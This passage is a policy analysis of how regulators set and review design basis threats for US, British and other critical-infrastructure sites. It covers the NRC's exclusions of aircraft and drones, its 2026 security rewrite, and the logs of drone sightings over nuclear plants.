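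A separate on-call team assesses every reported threat to a licensed site. It can send selected licensees a threat advisory with information to consider in their security operations. An advisory can be issued without drafting a new rule or guide, but it does not change the design basis threat (DBT), which remains the basis for force-on-force exercises.

The staff also need a test for when a new tactic belongs in the DBT. According to the 2007 draft reply, they look for tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, and then ask intelligence and law enforcement agencies to comment. The NRC defended this limit by pointing out that there is no end to the attacks someone could imagine. The IAEA goes somewhat further and asks analysts to consider credible abilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated. The two tests overlap, because a tactic can be discussed long before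 anyone tries it. They differ most for a cheap, easily adapted new tool that has not yet appeared in intelligence about attackers.

### How other regimes compare

In Britain the government owns the DBT and classifies it as SECRET. ONR describes it as a series of planning assumptions about terrorist groups and other adversaries. The government keeps ownership because the DBT also divides responsibility. Operators have to defeat attackers up to the stated level, and the state takes primary responsibility for stronger ones. The government reviews the DBT annually and routinely revises it every three years. Between revisions, ONR expects operators to gather their own threat intelligence, in proportion to what they hold. No statute explicitly requires operators to use the DBT, but ONR requires it before approving a security plan.

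The British system also has triggers for individual sites. Nuclear Institute guidance advises operators to repeat their vulnerability assessment, which looks for weaknesses that the assumed attackers could exploit, after a major modification or a change in the site's theft or sabotage category, the DBT, or "any founding assumptions". The last trigger covers errors that no official document has yet acknowledged.

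Three regimes outside the nuclear industry divide the work differently. The Interagency Security Committee, which sets security standards for US federal buildings, maintains a restricted design basis threat (DBT) for civilian agencies. Its risk management standard sets intervals for reassessing buildings, not for updating the DBT, so an assessor may evaluate a building on schedule but against an old description of attackers.

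The North American grid has no common threat statement. Under CIP-014, a physical security standard written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), each transmission owner identifies which of its substations could cause widespread failures if damaged. The company that owns or operates such a substation then evaluates the threats to it based on local conditions, past attacks on similar sites and official warnings. Each company can therefore respond to its own circumstances, but neighbouring companies can reach different conclusions about the same attackers.

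Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the US Department of Homeland Security ranked high-risk chemical plants in four tiers. Plants had to resubmit information regularly so that the department could rank them again. The programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023 after Congress did not renew it, and the department could then no longer enforce the resubmission deadlines or inspect plants under the programme.

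| Regime | Who keeps the threat statement | Regular interval | Triggers for an earlier look | What operators must do, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guidance | The state | Review every 12 to 18 months, as an example | Events, legal changes, changes at sites, proposals | Each state decides |
| US nuclear plants | NRC | Review every 12 months | Information that calls the DBT into question | Meet the date in each order or rule; about 12 months for the 2009 security rule |
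| British civil nuclear sites | Government | Review every year, routine revision every 3 years | New or emerging threats; for a site's own assessment, changes to the site, the DBT or founding assumptions | Apply the DBT in the security plan to win ONR approval |
| US federal buildings | Interagency Security Committee | Reassess each building at least every 3 years, or every 5 at the two lowest security levels | New construction, major renovation or a new lease | A committee of the building's tenants chooses measures and records the risks it accepts |
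| North American grid (CIP-014) | No common statement; each company evaluates its own threats | Reassess substations every 30 months, or every 60 if the last assessment found none critical | Security plans must provide for evaluating evolving threats | Write a plan within 120 days of an outside check of the assessment, then follow the plan's own timetable |
| US chemical plants (CFATS, lapsed 2023) | Department of Homeland Security | Resubmit information every 2 years in the top two tiers, every 3 in the others | Material changes at the plant, to be reported within 60 days | Submit a security plan within 120 days of official notice |

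Few of these deadlines are for having working protection in place. CIP-014 gives a company 120 days to finish a plan but lets it set the dates for building what the plan describes. NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, published on 27 March 2009, was stricter and required existing plants to comply by 31 March 2010. Many of them had been working under the earlier security orders for years, which probably made the one-year deadline easier to meet than it would have been for an entirely new threat.

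### Fixed dates or events

Reviews held at fixed intervals can start without anyone first noticing a change. This matters most when a threat grows slowly and no single incident seems important enough to call the agencies together. Scheduled reviews also help junior officials and operators, who can raise a doubt without first having to argue that the DBT is wrong.

The main danger of an annual review is that it becomes routine. Reviewers who expect to meet again next year can put off a difficult question, and a team that has confirmed the same entries several times may assume they are still correct. The interval also has to give reviewers enough time to do the work. After September 2001, the US intelligence agencies needed until January 2003 to finish a new assessment, so a country that repeats the whole process every 12 months could start one review before finishing the last. The NRC's annual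 report seems to take less work, since one branch writes it from intelligence that it follows all year.

Event triggers allow a faster response and focus attention on the part of the threat model that has changed. They work best for changes that someone is certain to know about. For example, an operator knows when it plans to store a new kind of nuclear material, and a regulator can require a report before the material arrives. Event triggers work less well for changes among attackers, because someone has to decide that an event is significant, and officials are more likely to do so after a spectacular attack than after a series of minor ones. A spectacular attack can also draw too much attention to one method of attack while others develop.

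The case for using both is strong, and the IAEA, NRC and British arrangements all do. How often to revise the DBT is harder to settle. Sites like the Department of Energy's could not keep up with a new DBT every year, since most of them expected to need 24 to 60 months to meet a single version. The British interval of 36 months falls within that range. Reviewing every year and revising every three lets officials look for problems more often than they ask sites to rebuild. However, an error found just after a revision may go uncorrected for almost three years unless officials treat it as urgent.

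A fixed date is most forceful when the rule expires on it. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that all future NRC regulations will include a conditional sunset date of no more than five years. This makes it harder to leave an old rule alone, because officials have to act to keep it. The risk is that requirements can lapse without any finding that the threat has fallen, as happened when CFATS was not renewed. Keeping the old rule in force until the authority finishes its review would be safer, but it would also weaken the pressure to finish.

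### Do scheduled reviews change anything?

There is little public evidence that regulators regularly review their threat models and revise them as a result. The NRC says it regularly reviews its DBTs and revises them when appropriate, but most of its threat analysis is secret, including any reasoning that links a particular review to a particular change. The larger changes since 2001 that the public can trace had other causes. The September 11 attacks led to the 2003 orders, which led to most of the 2007 rule, and the 2022 guide followed changes to the rules and lessons from inspections.

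The March 2006 order, which updated the adversary characteristics 35 months after the previous DBT order, is the best candidate for a change that came from routine review. Its date fits a process in which officials keep checking the threat and act when they find something, but the order could equally be a late consequence of the September 11 attacks or a response to specific intelligence.

A long period without public changes is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the reviewers looked carefully and found the DBT still sound, or that they repeated last year's conclusions. Britain's revisions are routine, but an outsider cannot tell how much the text changes from one edition to the next. When the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its security regulations in 2026, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules had for too long reflected "the threats and technologies of the past", though he was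 also arguing for lighter regulation.

At the time of the September 11 attacks, the Department of Energy's design basis threat dated from 1999. With reviews every 12 to 18 months, at least one would have been due before the attacks, while a three-year cycle might have included none. But a review would have helped only if analysts had recognised how attackers were changing, which they had not done in the 1998 intelligence assessment.

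Feedback from users led the IAEA to revise its own guide substantially, which shows the value of asking them, but the drafting was slow. The 2009 edition listed "cyber skills" among the attributes of attackers but said little about how to assess them. States raised other gaps at a workshop in 2014, and a technical meeting in February 2016 confirmed that States needed to consider cyber threats when defining a DBT. The following month, IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016) set out a plan to revise the guide by the end of 2018. The new edition appeared in May 2021, about two and a half years late and twelve years after the first.

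Regulators could supply better evidence without revealing anything about the assumed attackers. They could publish the date of each review, whether it led to a revision, and how many months sites then took to comply. An attacker might still infer from the date of a revision that defences were about to change, so a regulator might release the figures several years late or combine them over a decade. Outsiders could then compare how often scheduled reviews and reviews prompted by events lead to a revision.

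## Who decides which attackers a plan may leave out?

Even after reviewers confirm that an attacker exists, the authority can decide that operators need not prepare for it. The State may take over the defence above a chosen level of capability, or officials may adjust the assumed threat for policy reasons such as cost or caution. Both grounds are legitimate, but readers cannot tell from an attacker's absence in a threat statement whether officials had a good reason, had a bad one or forgot.

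### Where the operator's duty ends

A power company cannot own anti-aircraft missiles, so the State has to deal with some attackers. Britain sets the limit of the operator's responsibility in the design basis threat (DBT) itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 rule instead limits the DBT to the largest adversary against which a private security force can "reasonably be expected to defend". Guards at American plants generally have only the weapons available to civilians, and the commission thought it unreasonable for the DBT to include an attacker whom only military weapons could stop.

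A 1967 rule already excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the state". The commission wrote it amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, and meant it for attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. Commenters on the 2007 rule asked whether Al-Qaeda was such an enemy. The commission answered that the DBT describes what attackers can do, regardless of their identity, sponsor or nationality. It added that it could expect more of private guards if they gained better means of response, as Congress had begun to allow in 2005.

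This test comes close to breaking the IAEA's rule against counting a site's existing defences when describing the threat. The NRC leaves out some adversaries because it judges that no lawful private defence could stop them, so the defence still shapes the description of the threat. The NRC's approach can be sound as long as someone else is ready to stop the attackers it leaves out.

Several commenters therefore asked for a clear boundary between the licensee's duties and the government's. The commission said a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and wanted plants, police and federal agencies to plan a joint response. It also expected guards to keep resisting an attacker stronger than the DBT, though less effectively. Joint planning reduces the risk that agencies will argue over responsibility during an attack, but it leaves no single body with a duty to show that it could stop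 an attacker slightly stronger than the DBT.

Other commenters concluded that the federal government should guard the plants itself. The commission had studied and rejected that idea in 1976, and it rejected it again after 2001. It expected to need more than 7,000 new federal workers, over twice its own staff, at a cost that might exceed $1 billion a year. It also feared confusion in an emergency if reactor operators and guards had different employers.

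Officials sometimes exclude an attacker from one part of the threat model but cover the same person in another. The NRC does not count police or National Guard members posted at a plant's gates as possible insiders, because their own organisations screen them and they cannot enter the protected area unescorted. If an attacker infiltrated one of those organisations, the NRC would treat that person as an outside attacker using deception, which the DBT includes.

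The treatment of research reactors is harder to defend. In 2007, those with Category I quantities of highly enriched uranium did not have to protect against the DBT at all. The commission reasoned that most research reactors hold little material, in a form that is hard to handle or disperse. It also waived some other requirements for uranium that was hard to separate and gave off more than 100 rem per hour at three feet, roughly the dose rate in the IAEA's provision on irradiated fuel. The commission kept this waiver even though its 2007 rule added to the public DBT that attackers are "willing to kill or be killed". Radiation can disable a thief, but the waiver also relies partly on thieves being afraid of it. The research reactors that still used highly enriched uranium were due to convert to a less dangerous fuel, which would gradually reduce the problem.

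### What policy may add or subtract

A precaution is easier to adopt when it adds little burden. The commission added a cyber-attack to the public DBT in 2007, partly because a national strategy of February 2003 suggested that such attacks would become more frequent and more capable. Plants had been under orders to address their computer vulnerabilities since February 2002, so the commission concluded that the change would not add to their burden.

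A 1987 federal appeals court ruling, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, bars the commission from weighing cost when it sets the level of protection. Some commenters suspected that the word "reasonably" let the commission consider cost anyway. The commission denied this and said it based the DBT on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards.

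The evidence leaves room for judgement. To choose the size of the attacking force, the staff analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones. But the government's terrorism report for 2001 described 11 September as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted one act by four teams. An analyst has to decide how to count such attacks before calculating anything, and the choice can affect the result.

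GAO reviewed how the NRC had handled these judgements and reported in March 2006 that the process behind the 2003 DBT was generally logical and well defined. However, the staff who assessed the threat had also collected the industry's comments on their draft, and they later removed some weapons to which the industry had objected. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO did not establish that industry pressure had caused the changes, but it thought they made it appear that staff had considered what the industry found feasible to defend against as well as what terrorists could do. It recommended that a different office collect industry comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably face.

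In the 2007 rule the commission kept its discretion, arguing that detailed criteria would "unnecessarily limit the Commission's judgment". This argument has some merit, since a written formula can go out of date as easily as a threat statement. But without criteria, an auditor or a later commissioner can't easily tell whether the commission excluded an attacker because of the guards' legal limits or because of the industry's objections.

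The IAEA's safeguard, a written reason for every exclusion, is most useful if it separates evidence from policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts conclude in a threat assessment that attackers could cut through a door in five minutes, but the authority tells operators to assume eight because stronger doors are too expensive. If the file contains only the eight, officials may mistake it for an intelligence finding ten years later. If it contains both figures and the reason, they can check whether stronger doors have become cheaper. The recorded reason also matters when the State has promised to stop an excluded attacker. If the promise depended on a nearby military unit, the authority has to reopen the exclusion when the unit moves away.

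### The dispute over aircraft

Because the 11 September attackers used airliners, many people expected the new American DBT to include attacks by airliner. In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizens' group, petitioned the commission to make plants able to withstand the impact of a jumbo jet. It proposed putting shields of steel beams and cables, which it called "beamhenges", some distance from the important buildings. About 820 of the comments on the 2007 rule supported these or similar barriers.

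The commission left aircraft out of the DBT and refused to require the shields. It argued that actively stopping an aircraft requires military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, which belong to the Department of Defense. Someone would have to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire in very little time, and firing could endanger people living nearby. The commission also pointed to better aviation security since 2001, including reinforced cockpit doors and closer screening of passengers.

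The commission did require plants to limit the damage after an impact. In February 2002 it had ordered them to plan for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, using equipment they already had or could readily get. Inspections in 2002 and 2003 found significant differences between plants, so the commission issued more guidance in 2005 and further orders in June 2006.

The argument about missiles does not apply to the steel shields in the petition, because a private company could build a shield without weapons or permission to fire. The commission argued against the shields separately, claiming that the measures for limiting damage were enough. It cited engineering studies of a limited number of plants, which found a low likelihood that an aircraft would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. The studies also indicated that staff would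 have time to act if a release did occur. The commission published a summary of the assessment, and it was planning or conducting studies of other plants when it issued the rule. The case for leaving aircraft out of the DBT was therefore stronger on shooting them down than on shielding the buildings.

Leaving aircraft out also meant that no operator had to work out whether a shield, a stronger wall or a different layout would be worth the money at its own site.

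Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and others challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, which upheld it in 2009. The court had to decide only whether the commission had acted lawfully and explained itself adequately, not whether its judgement about aircraft was right.

In the same year, the commission dealt with part of the problem through a safety rule on aircraft impact, 10 CFR 50.150, which applies to new reactor designs and leaves the DBT unchanged. According to Reason's *Nuclear Power Regulators Scrap Rule*, an opinion article in a magazine critical of regulation, developers had to show that the core would remain intact after a crash like those of 11 September. The article also quotes the commission's statement that compliance "is not needed for adequate protection", which means the rule added a margin beyond what the commission considered necessary.

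The article attributes three design iterations and more than two years of delay at the Vogtle plant in Georgia to the rule. The plant's two new reactors ran over budget by more than $15 billion, but the rule's share of that is unknown. The article's source for the delay, a partner in a venture capital firm, concedes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to put an exact price on the delay. Still, building resistance into a new design is likely to cost less than adding it to a finished plant, which is the best argument for treating new reactors differently.

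In December 2025, following an executive order on expiry dates for energy regulations, the NRC issued a "Sunset Rule" that would have given its aircraft rule, 10 CFR 50.150, a conditional end date. That item drew some significant adverse comments, so the NRC (2026) removed it from the package on 8 January. Several accounts say that the NRC abolished the aircraft rule in 2026, but its notices describe a slower process, and the Reason article is mistaken in saying that the NRC rolled the rule back in January.

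The commission then answered the adverse comments and kept to its plan, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026). The NRC (2026) published the new final rule on 8 April. According to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), the aircraft impact assessment rule will end on 8 April 2027 unless the commission invites public views on costs and benefits and then extends the date by up to five years.

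The April notice therefore keeps the aircraft rule in force through 2026 and schedules it to end in spring 2027. If it lapses, designers of new reactors will no longer have to assess an aircraft attack, which the DBT also omits. The public will then depend on aviation security, general safety standards for buildings and plans for limiting damage, which may be enough. The IAEA's safeguard would still require a written reason for leaving the attack out, and a scheduled expiry does not provide one.

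### The NRC's 2026 proposal

On 26 June 2026 the NRC (2026) published a proposal to rewrite much of its security rulebook. An executive order of May 2025 had told it to reduce unnecessary burdens and to be "responsive to credible risks". The commission estimates net savings over 30 years of $561 million, discounted at 7 per cent a year, or $1.01 billion at 3 per cent, with almost all of the savings going to the industry. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) calls the package an "omnibus" because it also covers matters such as drug testing and staff fatigue. The estimate therefore includes more than what plants would save on guards.

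| Subject | Current requirement | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Public description of attackers (10 CFR 73.1) | General terms set in 2007 | No change of substance |
| Armed responders at a reactor site | At least ten | No fixed minimum; each site justifies its own number |
| Review of a site's security programme | Every 24 months | Timing depends on risk |
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year |
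| Each shift member's part in a force-on-force exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Some spent fuel stores outside an operating reactor's protected area | Reactor security rules, including the DBT | Option to follow rules that do not require defence against the DBT |
| Category II nuclear material | Requirements from 1979 | Stronger requirements, including prompt detection |

The public could comment until 27 July 2026. The commission proposes that a final rule take effect 30 days after publication, with 180 days allowed for compliance. Even if it had published the final rule the day after comments closed, plants would not have had to comply until late January 2027, so they will not have to meet the new requirements in 2026. Existing licensees that comply with the current reactor rule could also keep their present programmes indefinitely, because the proposal treats those as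 sufficient.

### The NRC's case and its critics

The NRC presents the change as a move from decades-old prescriptive rules to performance-based ones. Under the proposal, a reactor site would still have to detect, assess, intercept and neutralise attackers up to the level of the DBT at all times, but it could choose how. Modern sensors, for example, can outperform human eyes under the lighting level the current rule requires. A fixed minimum of ten responders may also make little sense for a small new reactor whose design makes a large release of radioactivity very difficult.

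The proposal takes this reasoning furthest for plants with no "achievable target sets", meaning combinations of equipment that DBT attackers could disable to cause a release above set dose limits. A plant that could show it has none, without relying on guards, alarms or operators, would be exempt from the rest of the main reactor security rule, although other requirements, such as those on cyber security and staff access, would remain. If the DBT assumes attackers who are too weak, a plant could pass the analysis and lose most of the protection that would have helped against stronger ones.

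The commission justifies the cuts in training by the record of existing plants. It describes their programmes as mature and full-scale exercises as the most resource-intensive part. Each site would still hold at least one full force-on-force exercise a year. The argument is weaker for a new plant with no record, and the commission asked the public whether to limit the cuts to experienced sites.

UCS objected the day the NRC announced the proposal. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, UCS's director of nuclear power safety, argues that the proposal is meant to let reactor owners spend less on security. He also notes that the NRC recently eliminated the security office it created after the 2001 attacks, and he sees a return to the complacency of earlier years.

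One of Lyman's objections concerns what the defence must prevent. The current rule requires plants to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, while the proposed rule would require them to prevent a release above the dose limits. Lyman says this would tolerate attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC says in its proposal that the new objective suits reactors without conventional cores, and that existing plants would meet it by continuing to prevent core damage. However, the new objective would not require existing plants to keep preventing core damage.

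The two sides also disagree about the police. Under the proposal, a plant could rely partly or entirely on law enforcement or other outside armed responders. Lyman warns that local officers have other priorities, may arrive late and lack the training to fight modern terrorists. He does not mention in his statement that a plant would need the commission's prior approval to rely entirely on outside responders. With that approval, much of the responsibility for defense would shift from the operator to the State, since police would face attackers whom the 2007 rule expects private guards to defeat.

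UCS welcomes the stronger protection for Category II material, which includes some high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). This fuel is more enriched than that of ordinary reactors and is planned for many new small reactors. After the 2001 attacks, government studies found new vulnerabilities in the protection of nuclear material. The commission sent orders to fuel plants holding Category I and Category III material, but at the time only research and other non-power reactors held Category II material. It recorded extra measures at those reactors in letters and never wrote general measures for the category. Nearly 25 years later, demand for HALEU has brought the gap back to the commission's attention.

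### A new threat model or new measures?

The NRC chairman complained that the existing rules reflected past threats, but the proposed amendments would leave the description of the threat in 10 CFR 73.1 unchanged. The rewritten reactor rule still refers to the design basis threat "as stated in § 73.1". The protected details behind that text may have changed. However, the published reasons for most of the security changes concern better technology, experience at existing plants and cost, and include no new findings about attackers. The main exception is the Category II changes, which the commission links to changes in the threat after 2001.

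The proposal could still change which attackers a site prepares for. Operators of some spent fuel stores could choose rules that no longer require them to protect against the design basis threat (DBT). The commission openly bases this exclusion on consequences, reasoning that fuel in robust dry casks poses a smaller danger than a working reactor.

The commission also wants to let authorised people view protected security information over computer networks. One reason it gives is that the DBT focuses on "threats posed by non-state actors". 10 CFR 73.1 contains no such limit, and in 2007 the commission said that the DBT does not focus on the identity or sponsorship of attackers. A foreign intelligence service might steal a site's security plan without attacking the site, and the 2007 position gives no reason to ignore that threat. The proposal requires recognised security controls on these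 networks, but officials choosing the controls may take state attackers less seriously if they believe that the DBT already excludes such attackers.

Performance-based rules also make an error in the DBT more dangerous. The present rule requires a site to have at least ten armed responders, even if its DBT understates the attackers. Without that minimum, the site may have only as many as the faulty DBT seems to justify. Frequent drills and a fixed review every 24 months give staff regular chances to notice a problem, but the proposal would halve the number of drills and let the interval between reviews vary. The NRC might catch the error in its separate annual threat review, but that review covers attackers in general, while the site's own staff know how their guards, doors and alarms perform together.

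## How have small drones entered security plans?

Over a period of years, small drones became cheap and easy to fly, and no single event forced American officials to decide what this meant for nuclear plants. Scheduled reviews exist to catch this kind of gradual change. Many non-state groups abroad already use commercial and hobby models for tactical purposes, according to Bowers's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024), a presentation by the head of the NRC's reactor security branch. Drones therefore met the NRC's test for considering a new tactic.

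### The NRC's conclusion of 2019

The NRC's *Executive Summary for “Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles”* describes five steps for examining a new tactic. The agency's staff first do a routine review of intelligence, then a deeper assessment, then consult other government agencies, and then do a technical analysis of how someone could use the tactic against American nuclear facilities. If the commissioners tell them to continue, the staff collect the views of outside parties, and the commissioners decide whether to add the tactic to the design basis threat (DBT).

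In 2017 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff told the commissioners that they would evaluate drones. They finished the second step of the agency's review procedure that November and the third in September 2018, and worked on the technical analysis with Sandia, a federal laboratory. In October 2019 the NRC published an unclassified summary. The agency had found no "risk-significant vulnerabilities" at power plants or Category I fuel plants that someone could exploit with drones to cause radiological sabotage or steal nuclear material. On 30 October it announced that it would not require power plants to defend against drone attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Will Not Require Drone Defenses*. The staff stopped at the fourth step, and outside parties comment only at the fifth, so operators and citizens' groups had no chance to dispute the finding before the announcement.

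The staff concluded that drones could not do serious enough harm to the plants as they stood, not that attackers lacked drones. The IAEA warns against relying on existing defences in this way because they may not last. The risk is small at existing reactors, whose heavy concrete structures also serve safety purposes, so an operator cannot simply remove them. The risk is larger for new designs that had no final layout in 2019. If the DBT does not mention drones, designers have no security requirement to check whether a lighter building would resist them.

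The staff also considered drones as a means of spying. They reasoned that the DBT already assumes a knowledgeable insider, who could give attackers at least as much information as aerial video. That is a sound reason not to redesign the defence, since the guards must already be able to beat a group with such information. But buying a camera drone is easier and less risky than recruiting an insider, so more groups might reach the level of knowledge that the DBT describes.

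In April 2019, the Department of Energy's inspector general warned that small drones were becoming more available and capable, and recommended that the department update its security controls. The department began revising its design basis threat (DBT), according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones*, which criticised the NRC for taking no action that year on much the same technology. Both decisions could be right, because the department guards nuclear weapons and different kinds of buildings, but outsiders cannot check because the details of both analyses are classified.

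### How long does the conclusion hold?

The NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2020), a fact sheet for the public, carefully limited its conclusion to "currently available commercial drones", so the finding would become dated as better models went on sale. The NRC promised to keep monitoring the technology but set no public date for repeating the analysis.

In a January 2025 memorandum to Donald Trump, Sokolski (2025) argued that events had made the 2019 finding out of date. He wrote that drones far larger than those sold to hobbyists had flown over American dams, power lines and reactors, and that reports of drones over nuclear plants were rising sharply. The 2019 finding did not cover these larger drones, so they do not contradict it, but they raise a question it cannot answer.

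That month the NRC also issued a new edition of its fact sheet, *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025), which leaves out the sentence about vulnerabilities and the account of the technical analysis. It instead describes plants as hardened structures that are built to withstand hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes and can defend against threats up to the DBT. The editors may only have wanted a shorter text, or the staff may no longer have been willing to repeat the sentence about vulnerabilities. Readers can't tell from the new edition whether anyone has redone the analysis with newer drones.

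NRC officials were still defending the general conclusion in March 2026, at a public meeting about the closed Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. NEPM's *In Plymouth visit, feds field questions on Pilgrim nuclear plant inspections* (2026) reports that Mary Lampert, a member of a state advisory panel, raised the danger of missile-carrying drones to the casks of spent fuel stored there. An NRC spokesman answered that the agency had considered such an attack and that contamination beyond a small radius around the cask was highly unlikely. Lampert called this "blatantly incorrect". The date of the latest analysis would have helped the panel more than either assertion and would have told an attacker little.

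The public text of the DBT does not mention drones, and the rewrite the NRC (2026) proposed in June would not add them. The protected documents may cover them, however.

### The log of sightings

Since 1 January 2024, nuclear operators have had to report suspicious drone flights within four hours to the NRC, the FBI, local police and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Reporting was previously voluntary. Plants filed 15 reports between 1 January and 10 December 2024 and 11 more by 17 December, according to The War Zone's *Nuclear Power Plants Report Massive Uptick In Drone Sightings* (2024). On 20 December the NRC sent licensees a security advisory about the flights, but its text is restricted.

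In late October 2026 the NRC published its log of these reports after a freedom of information request from The Liberation Times. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counted 67 reports from 28 sites in 17 states between February 2024 and March 2026. None of the records identifies the drone's pilot. The NRC marked every report "Closed Unresolved", but nearly all of them also carry a note that the report is open until the agency's threat analysts have reviewed it. An outsider cannot tell from these labels whether an analyst finished reviewing a given case.

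Sites filed 33 of the 67 reports between 3 December 2024 and 24 January 2025, or more than four a week. During the other two years or so, they filed about one every three weeks. The peak coincided with a wave of reported drone sightings across the country, especially around New Jersey, that received heavy news coverage. The increase may reflect more drones or more guards watching for them. The log lacks the information needed to separate these explanations, such as how many hours guards spent watching the sky.

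The quality of the evidence also varies widely between entries. At the Surry plant in Virginia in December 2024, the control tower of a nearby military base confirmed a drone on its radar, according to Moltzen. At the Three Mile Island site in Pennsylvania in February 2026, the NRC recorded that a contract employee reported a drone with three lights, but neither the site's guards nor the state police could see it when they responded. Most of the reported flights took place after dark, when a witness may see little more than lights. Each of these two cases is one report in the log, as is a sighting of five drones, and several reports may describe the same drones.

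A well-supported sighting shows that someone flew a drone near a plant, but not who or why. The NRC has reassured the public about motive. Bowers reported that in every case where police had identified the operator, they judged the flight harmless and found no link to terrorism. This is evidence of harmless intent, but it comes from a biased sample, because a careless hobbyist is easier to find than someone trying not to be found. The 67 unresolved reports are not evidence for or against harmless intent.

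The log also cannot show whether the NRC's 2019 finding still holds, because that finding depended on what a drone could do to a plant, and the log mostly records where drones flew, how high and for how long. A hundred flights by camera drones could leave a plant's vulnerability unchanged, and a single flight by a more capable drone would matter more. The log can still help prompt reviews, since a cluster of flights over several plants is a reason to revisit the technical analysis.

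Sites have also had problems responding to drone sightings. Some could not reach the FAA, and some incident entries include no call to the FBI. Sites reacted differently to similar events. River Bend in Louisiana raised its state of alert after guards saw about five drones over the reactor building, but Millstone in Connecticut did not change its state of alert after guards saw four over the site.

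### Who may stop a drone

Guards at an American nuclear plant may watch and report a drone but have no authority to bring it down, according to both editions of the fact sheet. This is an extreme form of the division between operator and State, because the limit applies to drones of any size. The operator can still act on the ground, and Bowers advised licensees to reassess their guards' defensive positions, train staff to recognise drones, put up physical barriers and seek airspace restrictions.

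Government sites have more authority to act against drones. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the nuclear weapons sites, has counter-drone systems at its high-security laboratories and plants and warns that it may damage, destroy or confiscate an intruding drone. American sites that hold dangerous nuclear material can therefore have quite different rights to respond to a drone.

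Electricity companies met the same limit in GridEx VIII, a November 2025 exercise that tested how the North American grid would cope with combined cyber and physical attacks. NERC, which runs the exercise and developed the CIP-014 standard, released its lessons on 2 March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Utility Dive reported from the document that grid companies had "growing concern" about drone attacks and about their ability to protect important equipment.

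NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to work with industry to identify "legally accessible technology" against drones and to clarify what government support is available, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. These requests suggest that companies did not know which equipment they could lawfully use or whom to call for help. An exercise like GridEx is good for finding such gaps, because participants have to decide what they would do next, but it cannot close them. The next GridEx is in 2027.

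The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) advises grid companies to ask what they can do about drones "short of takedown". They can post signs, train staff, work with police and the FAA, and prepare a plan for response and recovery. At a remote substation with no staff, even noticing a drone is difficult.

Giving private guards more power to stop drones calls for caution. A falling drone can injure people, and some equipment that disables drones interferes with other radio signals, which American law restricts. If all the flights that police have explained so far were harmless, guards allowed to bring drones down would mostly have hit hobbyists. Congress gave the power to police instead. The SAFER SKIES Act allows trained state and local officers to detect, track, disable or seize drones that pose a credible threat to places such as critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Latest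 FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions On Drones Indicate An Increased Focus* (2026). Officers could not use these powers until the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security issued an interim rule on training, certification and approved equipment on 1 July 2026.

A plant's own guards do not have the new powers. Some of the flights in the NRC's log lasted five minutes or less, so police based in a nearby town would often arrive after the drone had gone. A plant may need officers with the right equipment on site, at least when the threat is higher, and neither the plant nor the police force has an obvious duty to pay for them.

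In May 2026 the FAA announced a proposal to restrict where drone pilots can fly, in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*. Sites in sixteen sectors, including energy, nuclear facilities and information technology, could apply for a restricted zone. A standard restriction would admit only operators who had already met strict safety and security standards. A special restriction would admit only those with express approval from the FAA and the agency sponsoring the site. Police could trace a pilot through Remote ID, the identification signal that drones broadcast, and violators could face fines, loss of their licence or criminal charges.

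A legal zone would mainly help by removing many innocent flights, though it will not stop a determined attacker. The remaining flights would deserve more suspicion, and a log like the NRC's would be easier to interpret. The FAA took comments until 6 July 2026. It is unclear whether it has since issued a final rule, and sites cannot apply for the new zones until one takes effect.

### Drones in wartime

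Wars abroad have given planners more direct evidence than the American sightings have. The IAEA recorded more than 160 drones near three Ukrainian nuclear power plants and the Chornobyl site on 13 and 14 May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *IAEA reports increased drone activity near Ukrainian nuclear sites*. That two-day count is more than twice the number of reports in the American log. The agency's teams still saw "significant risks", but they found no direct effect on nuclear safety, which suggests that the number of drones near a plant is a poor measure of the damage they do.

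On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The damage caused regional outages. About a month later Iran named American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as possible military targets in the Gulf. It then threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that is part of Stargate, a large programme of AI sites, but did not carry out the threat.

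The Bahrain case weakens an operator's otherwise reasonable argument that attacks by a national military are the State's responsibility, because a drone that had already been brought down still damaged the site. Even where air defences work, an operator may have to plan for fire, loss of equipment and a long repair. The NRC took a similar view of aircraft after 2001.

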